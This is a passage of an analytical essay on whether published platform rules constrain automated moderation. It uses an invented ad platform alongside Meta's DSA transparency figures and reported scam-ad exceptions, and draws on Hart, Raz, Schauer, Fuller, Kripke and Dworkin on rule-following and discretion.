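# Whether stated rules constrain automated and platform decisions

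## Stated rules and the steps that lead from them to a decision

Online platforms, like many firms and public offices, publish the rules by which they decide about their users and then leave most of the deciding to software. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, requires the larger ones to file a public record each time they restrict a user's content or account. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million such records from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025 alone. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions rather than statute law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*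 (2026).

On paper, private rulebooks govern a very large number of outcomes. But perhaps ten steps separate a written rule from an outcome, and people who did not write the rule make the choices at most of those steps.

### What counts as a rule and as a decision

A stated rule is a rule that an organisation has published as governing its decisions. Terms of service, the contract a user accepts on joining, are the obvious example. *SoK* (2022), a survey of fourteen platforms and about two hundred research papers, points out that few users read them. Platforms therefore restate the main prohibitions in plainer language as community guidelines or community standards. Advertising policies set out the rules for advertisers. Outside social media, a benefits office publishes eligibility criteria, such as the income below which a household qualifies. A published account of how a ranking algorithm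 orders posts also counts as a stated rule. It prohibits nothing, but readers rely on it to know how posts are ordered.

Article 14 of the EU's DSA requires a platform's terms to include much of this material. According to *Chapter III*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the terms must give information on the policies, procedures and tools of content moderation, "including algorithmic decision-making and human review". Freshfields, another law firm, adds that the DSA's transparency duties for terms extend to recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees.

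Besides removing posts and banning users, a platform can demote a post so that fewer people see it, attach a warning label, rank one seller above another, or charge one advertiser more than the next. A benefits office can refuse a claim. Software often makes these decisions without a person looking at the case. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports in its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) 23.8 million removals of unpaid posts in the EU in six months, 19.3 million of them automated. It lists demotions separately and notes that a demotion does not indicate a breach of the Community Standards, which list what Facebook forbids. Anyone who wants to know why a post was demoted therefore has to consult a different set of rules.

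### One advertisement, from the rule to the appeal

Suppose a platform called Plaza publishes the rule "no fraudulent ads". A firm called Harbour Yield submits an ad that guarantees savers a return of 3% a week and shows a photograph of a television presenter who has no connection to it. Both companies are invented, but the steps follow what Meta has published about its own process and what journalists have learned from its internal documents.

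Plaza's policy staff write the published text, which anyone can read. A three-word rule leaves most cases unclear, so real platforms add detail. Meta's *Unacceptable Business Practices* bars ads that use "identified deceptive or misleading practices" and gives examples, such as exaggerating a product's success or using a famous person's image with misleading tactics as bait. Harbour Yield's ad looks like an easy case under that list, at least to a reader who knows that the presenter never agreed.

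The next step is the internal guideline, which policy and operations managers write to show reviewers how to interpret the published rules. Outsiders see little of it. Meta says its reviewers use training materials and tooltips that define certain words, but that description doesn't include the definitions. A narrow interpretation can leave a broad rule with little effect. Police in Singapore once sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest, according to an internal presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Reuters reported this from internal documents in late 2025, in articles that appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach.

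Plaza cannot have people read every ad, so it trains a classifier, a program that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category, here fraud. The classifier learns from past ads that people have labelled "fraud" or "not fraud", and Plaza publishes none of these labels. Meta says that its reviewers mark which policy an item violates and that these marks are used to train its software. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that many of the people who do such work are outsourced, low-paid staff who decide in seconds and have to memorise complex policies that change often. If Plaza's reviewers approved celebrity investment ads last year, the classifier will tend to give such ads low fraud scores this year, even if the published rules prohibit them.

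Harbour Yield's ad receives a score of 0.88. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 88 of every 100 ads with that score are fraudulent. Engineers have to turn the written rule into something a program can compute, and they choose what the model takes into account: the wording, the image, the page behind the link and the age of the account. The advertiser never learns the score. At this stage, nothing has been decided about the ad. Meta (2022) describes two separate programs, a model that predicts whether content breaks a policy and an enforcement system that determines whether to delete the content, demote it or send it to a person.

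An automated system uses a threshold to decide when to act on a prediction, and it acts on cases that score above it. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) states that the company's systems may remove content when they are "near-certain" it breaches the rules, and that they send it for human review when they are less certain, but it doesn't give a numerical threshold. According to the internal documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more.

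A threshold produces both false positives, which are honest ads that the system stops, and false negatives, which are fraudulent ads that it lets through. Suppose that Plaza receives 10,000 ads in a day, 200 of them fraudulent, and that software rejects every ad that scores at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Fraudulent ads stopped | Fraudulent ads let through (false negatives) | Honest ads stopped (false positives) | Honest ads let through |
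|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 120 | 4 | 9,796 |
| 0.70 | 160 | 40 | 24 | 9,776 |

Both rows use the same rule and classifier, but the second has a lower threshold. Lowering it stops 80 more frauds, but 20 more honest advertisers lose their ads. Harbour Yield's score of 0.88 passes in the first row and fails in the second. The rule "no fraudulent ads" doesn't specify how many honest ads may be lost to stop one fraud, so whoever sets the threshold decides that using a goal of their own.

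Platforms seldom publish thresholds, but in Europe they must report on errors. The European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the contents of the yearly reports that the DSA requires. Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of items its software acted on that the company later restored. In the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For unpaid posts on Facebook alone, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta warns that some restored items were not errors and that some errors are never corrected. A larger limitation is that the rate covers only false positives, so it does not count fraud that went unnoticed.

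Plaza sets its threshold for automatic rejection at 0.95 and sends ads scoring between 0.70 and 0.95, including Harbour Yield's, to a queue for human review. The order of the queue and the number of reviewers both matter. Meta publishes its main criteria for the order, which are the severity of the possible harm, how fast people are sharing the content, and the likelihood of a violation. Engineers and budget holders decide how much weight each criterion gets and how many reviewers serve a given queue on a given day, and users cannot look up either.

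Plaza normally holds a queued ad back until a reviewer has seen it. But Plaza's commercial managers have agreed to let ads from partner agencies run while they wait for review, and Harbour Yield bought its ad through one of these agencies. Exceptions of this kind rarely appear in the published policy. The Reuters articles honoured by the Pulitzer Prizes describe a real one, known inside Meta as "mistake prevention". When automated systems flagged ads bought through Meta's top Chinese agencies, the ads stayed up pending a second, human review, which could take days or never happen. The name suggests a legitimate purpose, since false positives hurt honest customers too. Harbour Yield's ad runs for three days before a reviewer opens it and marks it as fraud.

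After finding that an ad breaks a rule, a platform still has to choose the sanction. Plaza rejects the ad and records a strike against the account, which it will close at the fifth strike. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* says Meta will reject a violating ad and may restrict the account behind it, but gives no number of strikes. Under Meta's internal thresholds, a small advertiser had to attract at least eight flags for financial fraud before being blocked, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. Meta also charged likely scammers below the 95% line more to win its ad auctions. Stone said the higher price was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in testing, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly.

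Harbour Yield now gets a notice. In the EU, Article 17 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, entitles users to a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a platform removes or demotes their content or suspends their account. Lawyers and product staff draft the templates for these notices. The user sees the notice, and the public can see a record of it. The record does not link to the content, so an outsider cannot compare the ad with the rule. The records are also often vague. Trujillo and colleagues summarise several earlier studies in which platforms mostly cited a breach of their terms without naming the provision. They also mention researchers who have tried to use language models to work out which clause a TikTok record refers to.

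Finally, Harbour Yield can appeal. Plaza decides who hears appeals. It tells users they may appeal but does not publish the instructions its reviewers follow. On Facebook and Instagram, advertisers and sellers in the EU filed about 393,000 complaints in the first half of 2025 over removals for unacceptable business practices, and Meta restored about 112,000 items, or 28%. The European Commission reports a similar figure for platforms generally, which have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Because users choose which decisions to contest, neither percentage is an error rate across all decisions.

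Victims of fraud have much less recourse than people accused of it. Facebook users filed about 306,000 complaints after Meta left up ads or other business content they had reported, and Meta then removed 803 items. Many of those users may have reported ads that were annoying but legitimate. Even so, appeals correct false positives far more often than false negatives.

Together, these choices make up the operative rule, which is the rule that actually determines outcomes once internal guidelines, thresholds, exceptions and staffing are counted. Plaza's operative rule is roughly that ads scoring 0.95 or more are rejected at once, and ads scoring between 0.70 and 0.95 are held until a reviewer is free, except that ads bought by partner agencies run while they wait. All other ads run, and Plaza closes an account at the fifth strike. Plaza can have this rule even if nobody there ever wrote it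 down in one place and no single person chose it.

### Rules for users and rules for the organisation

The rule "No fraudulent ads" is addressed to advertisers. When Harbour Yield's ad runs for three days, Harbour Yield has broken the rule, but it is much less clear that Plaza has. A prohibition on users does not by itself commit the platform to catching everyone who violates it. In its standards, Meta makes advertisers responsible for compliance and warns that review "may not detect all policy violations".

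Other published rules apply to the organisation itself. Meta states that it reviews each ad against its policies and that an advertiser can request another review, and only Meta can break those commitments. Eligibility criteria usually apply to both applicants and the office, since they set out what applicants must show and whom the office must pay. Rules that limit the organisation can be narrower than they sound. Meta states that it has "the same policies around the world, for everyone on Facebook". An advertiser who gets eight strikes and one who gets 500 may well face the same policy but different enforcement, which that statement does not cover.

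Meta made the same distinction in March 2026, when it announced a gradual move to enforcement led by newer AI systems. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the Community Standards would stay the same and only their enforcement would change. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If those results hold up in use, the operative rule will have moved much closer to the stated one without any change to the published text.

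For a given system and stated rule, the question is whether the rule fixes, influences or merely describes what the system does. The rule fixes a decision if the text and the facts of the case leave only one outcome and the system reaches it for that reason. It influences the system if a different text would change some decisions, while thresholds, exceptions and staffing settle the others. It merely describes the system if every case would have been decided the same way had nobody written the rule.

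## What it means for a rule to constrain a decision

A published policy can match every decision a system makes without having caused any of them. Suppose Plaza, the invented advertising platform, forbids fraudulent ads, and every ad it rejected last month was fraudulent. Its engineers may have built the system to apply the policy. Or the system may reject ads that lead to refund claims, because refunds cost Plaza money and fraudulent ads produce a lot of them. The policy staff may also have written the policy to describe what the software was already rejecting. Nobody could tell from the list of rejected ads which of these happened.

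A decision conforms to a stated rule if it matches what the rule requires, whatever caused the match. A rule constrains a system if some of the system's decisions would have been different without the rule or under a different one. To follow a rule, a decision-maker also has to take it as a guide. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* describes rule-following as a cluster of phenomena in which something general seems both to guide people and to constrain them "normatively", roughly by making some of their actions correct and others mistaken.

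A lorry with a speed limiter set to the legal maximum conforms to the speed limit. The limit constrains the lorry because the manufacturer would have set the limiter differently if the limit were different, even though the engine doesn't follow any rule. By contrast, a reviewer who misreads Plaza's policy may be trying to follow it and still reject an ad that it permits.

### Three tests and 1,000 decisions

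The match test compares outcomes with the rule. It needs only a record of decisions and someone who can say what the rule required in each case. The change test checks whether outcomes would change if someone altered only the rule. The conflict test measures how often the stated rule prevails when it and another of the organisation's objectives call for different decisions.

Suppose Plaza publishes its own commitment, "we reject fraudulent ads", and also wants as much revenue as it can get. It decides on 1,000 ads. For 950 of them, the decision that keeps the commitment is also the best one for revenue, because honest ads earn money and clumsy frauds cost more in refunds than they bring in. Plaza makes that decision in all 950 cases. The other 50 ads are fraudulent, but the buyers pay well and the victims rarely complain. Plaza rejects 10 of these and runs 40.

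Plaza's conformity is (950 + 10) / 1,000, or 96%, and its adherence in conflict cases is 10 / 50, or 20%. Plaza could truthfully publicize the first figure, but its commitment can account for at most one percentage point of it. A system that pursued revenue and had no rule about fraud would have reached 95%.

In general, if *c* is the share of conflict cases and *a* is the share of those in which the rule prevails, then

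conformity = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *a*,

provided that the system always gets the easy cases right. Conformity therefore can't fall below 1 − *c*, however little the rule matters. The table compares Plaza with three other imaginary systems.

| System | Conflict cases per 1,000 | Decided as the rule requires | Conformity | Adherence in conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaza | 50 | 10 | 96% | 20% |
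| Revenue only, some conflict | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Revenue only, little conflict | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 0% |
| Rule usually prevails, much conflict | 300 | 240 | 94% | 80% |

The system with the lowest conformity is the one whose rule prevails most often, so conformity is a poor guide to whether a rule constrains decisions. Spot checks are not much help either, because a random sample of 20 of Plaza's 1,000 decisions has about a 44% chance of containing no breach.

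The conflict test can also mislead. Perhaps Plaza rejected those 10 ads because a journalist had asked about them. Its decisions would then have matched the rule in 20% of conflict cases, but the rule wouldn't have constrained them, because Plaza would have rejected the same 10 ads without a published fraud rule. The change test is meant to detect this, ideally by running the same 1,000 ads through the same system with a different rule and comparing the results.

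Their choice of replacement rule matters. If they only delete the commitment, the 950 easy cases will come out as before, even if the system had consulted the rule every time, because the revenue goal alone is enough to produce those decisions. A better replacement is a rule that requires something the revenue goal doesn't, such as a ban on ads for payday loans. If profitable payday loan ads keep running after the ban, the published text probably has little connection with the decisions.

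A system can also pass the change test only where its operator has little to lose by complying. Plaza might update its software promptly whenever it revises its rule on image sizes, and lose nothing by doing so. An outsider would learn very little from this about what Plaza does when following a rule would mean losing a large customer.

### Accepting a rule as a standard

None of the three tests depends on what anyone thinks about the rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that an account of rules that left out people's attitudes toward them would miss what rules are. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) imagines someone who watches a traffic signal and concludes that when it turns red, the traffic will probably stop. For this observer the red light is a sign that traffic will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers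 treat it as a reason to stop, and they think a driver who ignores it has done something wrong. Hart calls the drivers' view the internal point of view and the observer's the external one.

An advertiser who studies Plaza's past decisions to guess the next one is in the observer's position. It is harder to tell whether anyone at Plaza is in the drivers' position. In *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, a thesis that criticises Hart's theory, Perry (2012) explains that a social rule, as Hart understood it, has an external aspect, which is behaviour, and an internal aspect, which is attitude. A classifier can produce the behaviour, but nothing in Plaza's scoring program resembles an attitude to the rule.

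Hart's account is less demanding than it first looks. He denied that having an obligation means feeling pressure, and pointed out that a hardened swindler can have an obligation to pay the rent and feel none. Following a rule doesn't require thinking about it either. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of the same book, Hart compares an adult who moves a chess piece correctly without reflection with a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square. Only the adult observes the rule, because the adult would cite it if challenged and criticises moves that break it, including their own. Hart concedes that people sometimes only pretend to have acted on a rule, and that tests for this can fail, but he doesn't think they always do.

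For a company, this suggests looking at the people who manage the software. When someone shows Plaza's managers one of the 40 fraudulent ads that ran, they may call it an error, remove it and have the engineers retrain the model. In that case, people at Plaza accept the rule, even though the software does not. If they reply that the advertiser is a valued customer, the 960 decisions that matched the rule look more like the baby's move.

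People can accept a rule and still make exceptions to it. Someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend to look after someone dangerously ill still accepts that people should keep promises, and Hart remarks that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule. The test is whether Plaza would openly cite the exception to justify a decision. It could easily defend an exception for ads that police run to catch fraudsters, but an exception for fraudsters who spend a lot would be much harder to defend in public. Managers who hide such an exception presumably know that it departs from the standard they profess.

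Hart also describes what happens when the person who applies a rule has the last word. Players of a game can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, then in one sense the score is whatever the scorer says, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the scorer decides. A scorer in that game can't make a mistake, and players who state the score can only be predicting the ruling.

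Plaza has the final say on its own platform in much the same way. If it plays the ordinary game, an advertiser who reads the policy and concludes that an ad is allowed is unofficially applying the same rule as Plaza. If it plays scorer's discretion, the advertiser is guessing what Plaza will decide. Hart says that the ordinary game survives isolated errors, but not frequent ones or a scorer who repudiates the rule. He doesn't say how many wrong rulings it takes to turn the ordinary game into scorer's discretion. Courts have real discretion where the wording of a law is unclear, but the commentary *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses that Hart thought this fell short of scorer's discretion.

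The direction of the errors seems to matter as well as their number. All 40 of Plaza's breaches favour Plaza. A cricket scorer who wrongly records 40 runs in 1,000 may just be careless, but if all 40 mistakes favour the home side, the players have good reason to think the scorer is no longer trying to apply the rule.

### Reasons a rule shuts out, and cases where it misfires

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes a rule as a reason to perform the required act combined with an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on some of the competing reasons. Suppose Colin promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. A cheaper school would leave Colin more money to spend, which is a reason to choose it. The promise doesn't weaken that reason, but it commits him not to act on it.

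A machine can't undertake to ignore a consideration, but its decisions can be unaffected by it. Let *x* stand for the facts that bear on whether an ad is fraudulent and *r* for the revenue the ad would bring. If the rule excludes revenue, the decision depends on *x* alone, and a fraudulent ad fails whatever the value of *r*. If the system only weighs the rule against revenue, a fraudulent ad gets through at some value of *r*. So an engineer can test for exclusion by holding the ad fixed and changing what its buyer spends. Removing the spending figure from the program's inputs doesn't guarantee exclusion, because the age of the account or the name of the agency may carry much the same information. In a company, exclusion also depends on who may intervene. When Plaza's commercial managers made an exception for partner agencies, they brought revenue back into a decision that was supposed to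 be about fraud.

Some critics doubt that exclusion is distinct from weight. In *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons*, Emran Mian argues that examples of exclusion in a strong sense are extremely difficult to find, while in any weaker sense it seems indistinguishable from weight. Suppose Plaza's system counts each fraudulent ad it runs as a loss of $5,000, and no fraudulent ad has yet been worth more than $4,000. The system rejects every one, just as it would if revenue were excluded. But it would run a fraudulent ad worth $2 million, which it would reject if revenue were excluded.

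Mian's objection therefore has some merit when people can see only behaviour, since a heavy weight and a true exclusion can produce identical records for years. It is weaker when they can read the program, where the $5,000 figure is written down. If the internal documents that Reuters described are a fair picture, Meta's far higher strike limits for valuable advertisers suggest that it weighed revenue rather than excluding it.

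The legal scholar Frederick Schauer was interested in a different kind of conflict, between a rule and its own purpose. Lawmakers who want only responsible people to drive may set a minimum age of sixteen. Schauer points out in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that such a generalisation will be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it.

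A decision-maker can treat the generalisation in a rule as a rule of thumb and depart from it whenever following it would defeat its purpose, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. Or the decision-maker can treat it as entrenched, which means that its wording is a reason to decide a certain way even when the result is wrong given its purpose. For Schauer, decision-making is rule-based only to the extent that people treat generalisations as entrenched. A restaurant with an entrenched "no dogs" rule turns away a well-behaved guide dog. The rule's words don't cover bears and pigs, although the owner presumably wouldn't want them either.

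Schauer adds an intermediate approach, rule-sensitive particularism, in which the decision-maker still looks for the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. He places all of these approaches on a continuum. A police officer with the power to ticket anyone driving over 55 miles per hour is near the rule-based end, while an officer told only to "ensure safe driving" has much more to decide.

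This account is fairly easy to apply to a machine, because Schauer describes a rule as a status that a generalisation has in relation to its justifications. We can tell whether a rule constrains a system by looking at cases where following the rule would not serve its purpose. Suppose Plaza bans ads that guarantee an investment return, in order to stop fraud. It receives an ad for an honest government bond that guarantees 4% a year, and an ad for a scam that says only that savers can "expect" 3% a week. A system with an entrenched rule rejects the bond ad and accepts the scam ad. A classifier trained on examples of fraud may well do the opposite, making better decisions that are less constrained by the written rule.

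Following a rule strictly can also serve the organisation's interests. In Schauer's terms, Meta's policies were under-inclusive when they failed to cover most of the scams that police in Singapore had reported. A company that follows such policies to the letter may also keep the revenue from the scams they don't cover. A conflict test that counts only breaches of the text will miss this, because following the text is consistent with the revenue goal.

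### Congruence between rule and action

In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) set out eight requirements that a system of rules must meet to count as law. Its rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, reasonably stable and possible to obey. Officials break the eighth requirement, which Fuller called congruence between official action and declared rule, when they announce one rule and apply another.

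Congruence is the easiest of the ideas considered so far to apply to something without attitudes, because it is a relation between a text and what officials do. On the simplest reading, it requires only that the two match, so a system that gets the right results for the wrong reasons would satisfy it. But *Declaring Law* (2025), a law review article, summarises Fuller's eighth principle as a requirement to administer rules in a way consistent with their purpose. On that reading, Plaza ought to run the bond ad even though its own text forbids it. Anyone who measures congruence therefore has to choose first whether to compare decisions with a rule's wording or with its purpose.

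Fuller also extended the idea to situations that a government's announced rules don't cover. In a passage from the revised edition that the blogger DBx (2021) quotes, he says that a government should respect the justified expectations it creates by how it treats those situations. If Plaza has accepted ads for tarot readings for ten years without any rule about them, suddenly closing many of the advertisers' accounts might violate this principle, even though it would contradict nothing Plaza has published. Fuller was writing about governments, and a private company may owe its users less.

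In *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a study of how public authorities use algorithms, Smuha (2024) observes that once programmers turn a legal rule into code, the rule stops being prescriptive and becomes descriptive. No official then has to decide whether to obey it. That can prevent corruption and favouritism, but it does not guarantee congruence between rule and decision, because the system applies the code, which may differ from the rule.

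Idaho used a formula to set support budgets for disabled adults, and people whose budgets were cut brought a class action. The case revealed that the formula lowered a budget by $8,095 if the person had "other neurological impairment(s)", and by $5,715 if they had a high need for help with feeding. Someone who needed more help could therefore get less money. Smuha treats this as a failure of legality, the principle that official measures must be congruent with the law. The program applied the formula consistently to everyone, and nobody needs to have wanted the result. So congruence can fail without bad faith, and an investigator who looks only for a hidden motive may miss the failure.

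### What a record of behaviour can establish

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether there is a definite rule that a person or a system applies, which this section has so far assumed. The central passage, quoted in the lecture notes *Ludwig Wittgenstein Investigations*, states the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule. Saul Kripke developed this remark into a full argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it himself.

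Kripke's example is arithmetic. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past they used "plus" to mean not addition but "quaddition", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If they want to go on using the word as before, they should answer 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out, the argument runs roughly like this:

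1. If the person meant addition and not quaddition, some fact about them makes that true.
2. Their past answers are not that fact. There are finitely many of them, and every one fits both functions.
3. An instruction in their mind is not that fact either. Suppose they once told themselves to put two heaps together and count the result. The sceptic can give "count" a deviant reading too, and any further instruction that explains "count" will face the same difficulty.
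4. Nor is it a disposition to give certain answers, since dispositions are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and concern what someone will say and not what they should say.
5. The other candidates fail as well. They include a special inner experience, a mental image, the greater simplicity of addition, and a primitive state of meaning addition.
6. So there is no such fact. The same reasoning applies to the present, and nobody ever means anything by a word.

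The sceptic grants the person perfect memory and complete access to their own mind, so if the argument works, there is no fact to find, even with all the evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* extends this conclusion to facts about a person's social life. Kripke called the idea that all meaning vanishes "insane and intolerable", and most writers on the subject try to avoid it. The conclusion depends on the list in premises 2 to 5 being complete.

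Premise 2 is a much weaker claim than the conclusion, and it is the premise that matters most for Plaza. The rules "reject fraudulent ads" and "reject fraudulent ads unless the advertiser spends more than $10 million a year" fit Plaza's entire record equally well if no fraudster has ever spent that much.

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, responds by appealing to the community. He concedes that no fact about Jones alone makes it true that he means addition. Other people may still say that he does, provided that his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and that his wrong answers are not often bizarre. Even his mistakes should look like slips in the same procedure. Paul Boghossian and others object that this reply relies on what it gives up, because people must already be following a rule to comply with a standard for calling Jones an adder. The reply is still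 useful as a practical standard. Although Plaza agrees with informed outsiders on 96% of its decisions, its 40 wrong decisions all concern fraudsters who pay well, so they don't look like slips in a procedure for rejecting fraud.

Dispositional replies deny premise 4. On the simplest version, meaning addition is being disposed to answer with the sum. But some numbers are too large for any human brain to handle, so the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break even on a distant star it could never reach, and that a person might similarly be disposed to give the sum of numbers too large for them to add. Boghossian answered that the glass could be on the star without changing, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers.

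Mistakes are a further problem for the view that dispositions fix what people mean. Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. On this view, Smith has correctly calculated some other function instead of making a mistake in addition. Jared Warren proposed counting only dispositions in normal conditions, when people are clear-headed and sober. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even in normal conditions someone might mean a function other than addition and be answering wrongly, and that it's hard to rule this out without assuming that they mean addition.

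A program's dispositions are easier to examine than a person's. Anyone with access can learn its operative rule by running it on ads it has never seen. But if a program's dispositions alone defined its rule, the program could never break that rule, just as Smith could never add wrongly. Calling an output an error requires a standard from outside the program, such as the published text and a shared understanding of what it means.

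John McDowell rejects the assumption behind premise 3, that understanding a rule always means interpreting it by attaching a further statement of what it requires. The regress of instructions begins only if that assumption is true. McDowell holds that Wittgenstein wanted to expose it as a mistake, and that someone who has learned to add grasps what to do next without interpreting the rule. Barry Stroud similarly argues that the sceptic makes an impossible demand for facts from which we could learn how to use language without already understanding any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these replies may not settle the matter, because one can still ask what makes one answer correct and another incorrect.

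McDowell may well be right about people who understand a rule. But someone who has only Plaza's log of past decisions has to infer the rule from finite evidence, because the log doesn't record anyone's understanding of it. Premise 2 therefore holds for that observer, whichever account of meaning is true.

In practice, people make this inference by preferring simple rules to complicated ones. David Lewis gave a similar answer to Kripke, arguing that adding is more natural than quadding, which requires a special clause for large numbers. A common objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from which hypothesis is simplest, but this doesn't apply to an outside observer, who has no other way to know. Simplicity is a weaker guide to Plaza than to Jones, however, because Plaza has an obvious motive to make exceptions for its largest customers, while nobody has a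 motive to quadd. The more complicated rule is therefore a serious possibility in Plaza's case.

The record can still make some explanations of Plaza's decisions less likely. Forty fraudulent ads that ran are good evidence against the claim that Plaza rejects fraud whatever it costs. If Plaza changed its published text on a known date, an observer can run a rough version of the change test by comparing similar ads before and after that date. The comparison is weaker if Plaza also hired more reviewers that week. An observer can also send new ads to the live system, but this adds only a finite number of cases. If the record contains no conflict cases or rule changes, it can show that Plaza conformed to its rule but not that the rule constrained it.

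## The discretion that rules leave open

Testing whether a rule constrains a system means knowing what the rule requires in each case, and often it allows more than one answer. Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose among the decisions that the stated rule permits. Suppose Plaza also hosts its users' own posts and publishes the rule "do not glorify violence". After an army shells a market, a user posts a photograph of the ruins with the caption "Another historic victory for our fearless general, this time over a fruit stall". The caption literally praises the attack, but most readers would see that it is mockery.

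### Open texture and three senses of discretion

Hart called this feature of general words open texture. "Glorify" has a core of clear cases, such as a video of a killing captioned "well done, do it again", and a penumbra of cases on which competent readers disagree. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* says Hart traced the problem to two handicaps of rule-makers, who know too little about the cases that will come up and whose own aims are partly unsettled. Plaza's policy staff may never have thought about sarcastic praise. Until someone shows them the fruit-stall post, they haven't decided whether keeping praise of attacks off the site matters more to them than letting people ridicule a general.

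Longer definitions don't remove the penumbra. *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation* (Díaz and Hecht-Felella, 2021) quotes a definition of glorification used by a forum in which the largest platforms cooperate against terrorist content. It covers material that "glorifies, praises, condones or celebrates attacks after the fact". The first verb repeats the term being defined, and a literal reader could apply two of the others to the fruit-stall post. Platforms do penalise satire this way. Facebook took down the account of a prominent Emirati journalist who had posted satirical comments criticising a Hezbollah leader. Its policy allowed some discussion of banned groups if users would "clearly indicate their intent", but doing so usually spoils satire.

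The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, distinguished three senses of "discretion". Suppose a lieutenant wants a patrol made up of the five soldiers with the most experience and leaves a sergeant to choose them. The sergeant must judge who qualifies and can get it wrong. Dworkin calls this weak discretion. In a second weak sense, discretion means only that nobody can review or reverse a decision. Discretion is strong when the authority has set no standard for the choice, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men.

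If Plaza tells reviewers to remove a post when a reasonable reader would take it as sincere praise, reviewers need judgment to apply the rule, and one who removes the fruit-stall post has probably made a mistake. A mistaken decision is final if Plaza offers no appeal, but it is still mistaken. Dworkin complained that some legal theorists confuse finality with infallibility, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Reviewers have strong discretion only if Plaza tells them to keep or remove satire as they please, because neither decision would then breach a Plaza standard. Critics could still object if reviewers removed only jokes about one political party, but they would be appealing to a standard of fairness from outside Plaza's rules.

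Hart thought that judges make a limited amount of new law in the penumbra. Dworkin argued that this view commits him to strong discretion, and that Hart's theory therefore fails. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* replies that Dworkin's example of a sergeant choosing men for a patrol works because an army has a clear chain of command, whereas a court following its own precedents isn't taking orders from a superior. Plaza's reviewers are much closer to the sergeant than judges are, but Plaza itself is not, because it both writes and applies the standards.

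### Precise rules and vague standards

Plaza could shrink the penumbra by replacing its short rule with a list of specific bans, such as on approving words beside pictures of the dead or praise for certain named armed groups. Lawyers call such precise provisions rules and a vaguer phrase like "do not glorify violence" a standard. In a 1992 article, *Rules versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before people act, and an adjudicator does it for a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to find out in advance what they may do. Precision tends to be worth the extra work when similar cases come up very often.

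Suppose a precise rule costs Plaza an extra *F* to write and test and saves *s* on each case because reviewers decide faster. If its poorer fit costs an average of *m* per case, the rule is worth having over *n* cases when

*n* × (*s* − *m*) > *F*.

If *F* is $200,000 and *s* is $1.50, a rule that fits as well as the standard pays for itself after about 133,000 cases. If the rule causes one more wrong decision per 100 cases, and each costs $50, then *m* is $0.50 and Plaza needs 200,000 cases. With three more wrong decisions per 100, *m* equals *s*, and no number of cases makes the rule worthwhile. Kaplow pointed out that rules need not fit badly, since lawmakers could in principle make a rule as complicated as the judgment it replaces, but Hart's two handicaps limit how close they can get in practice.

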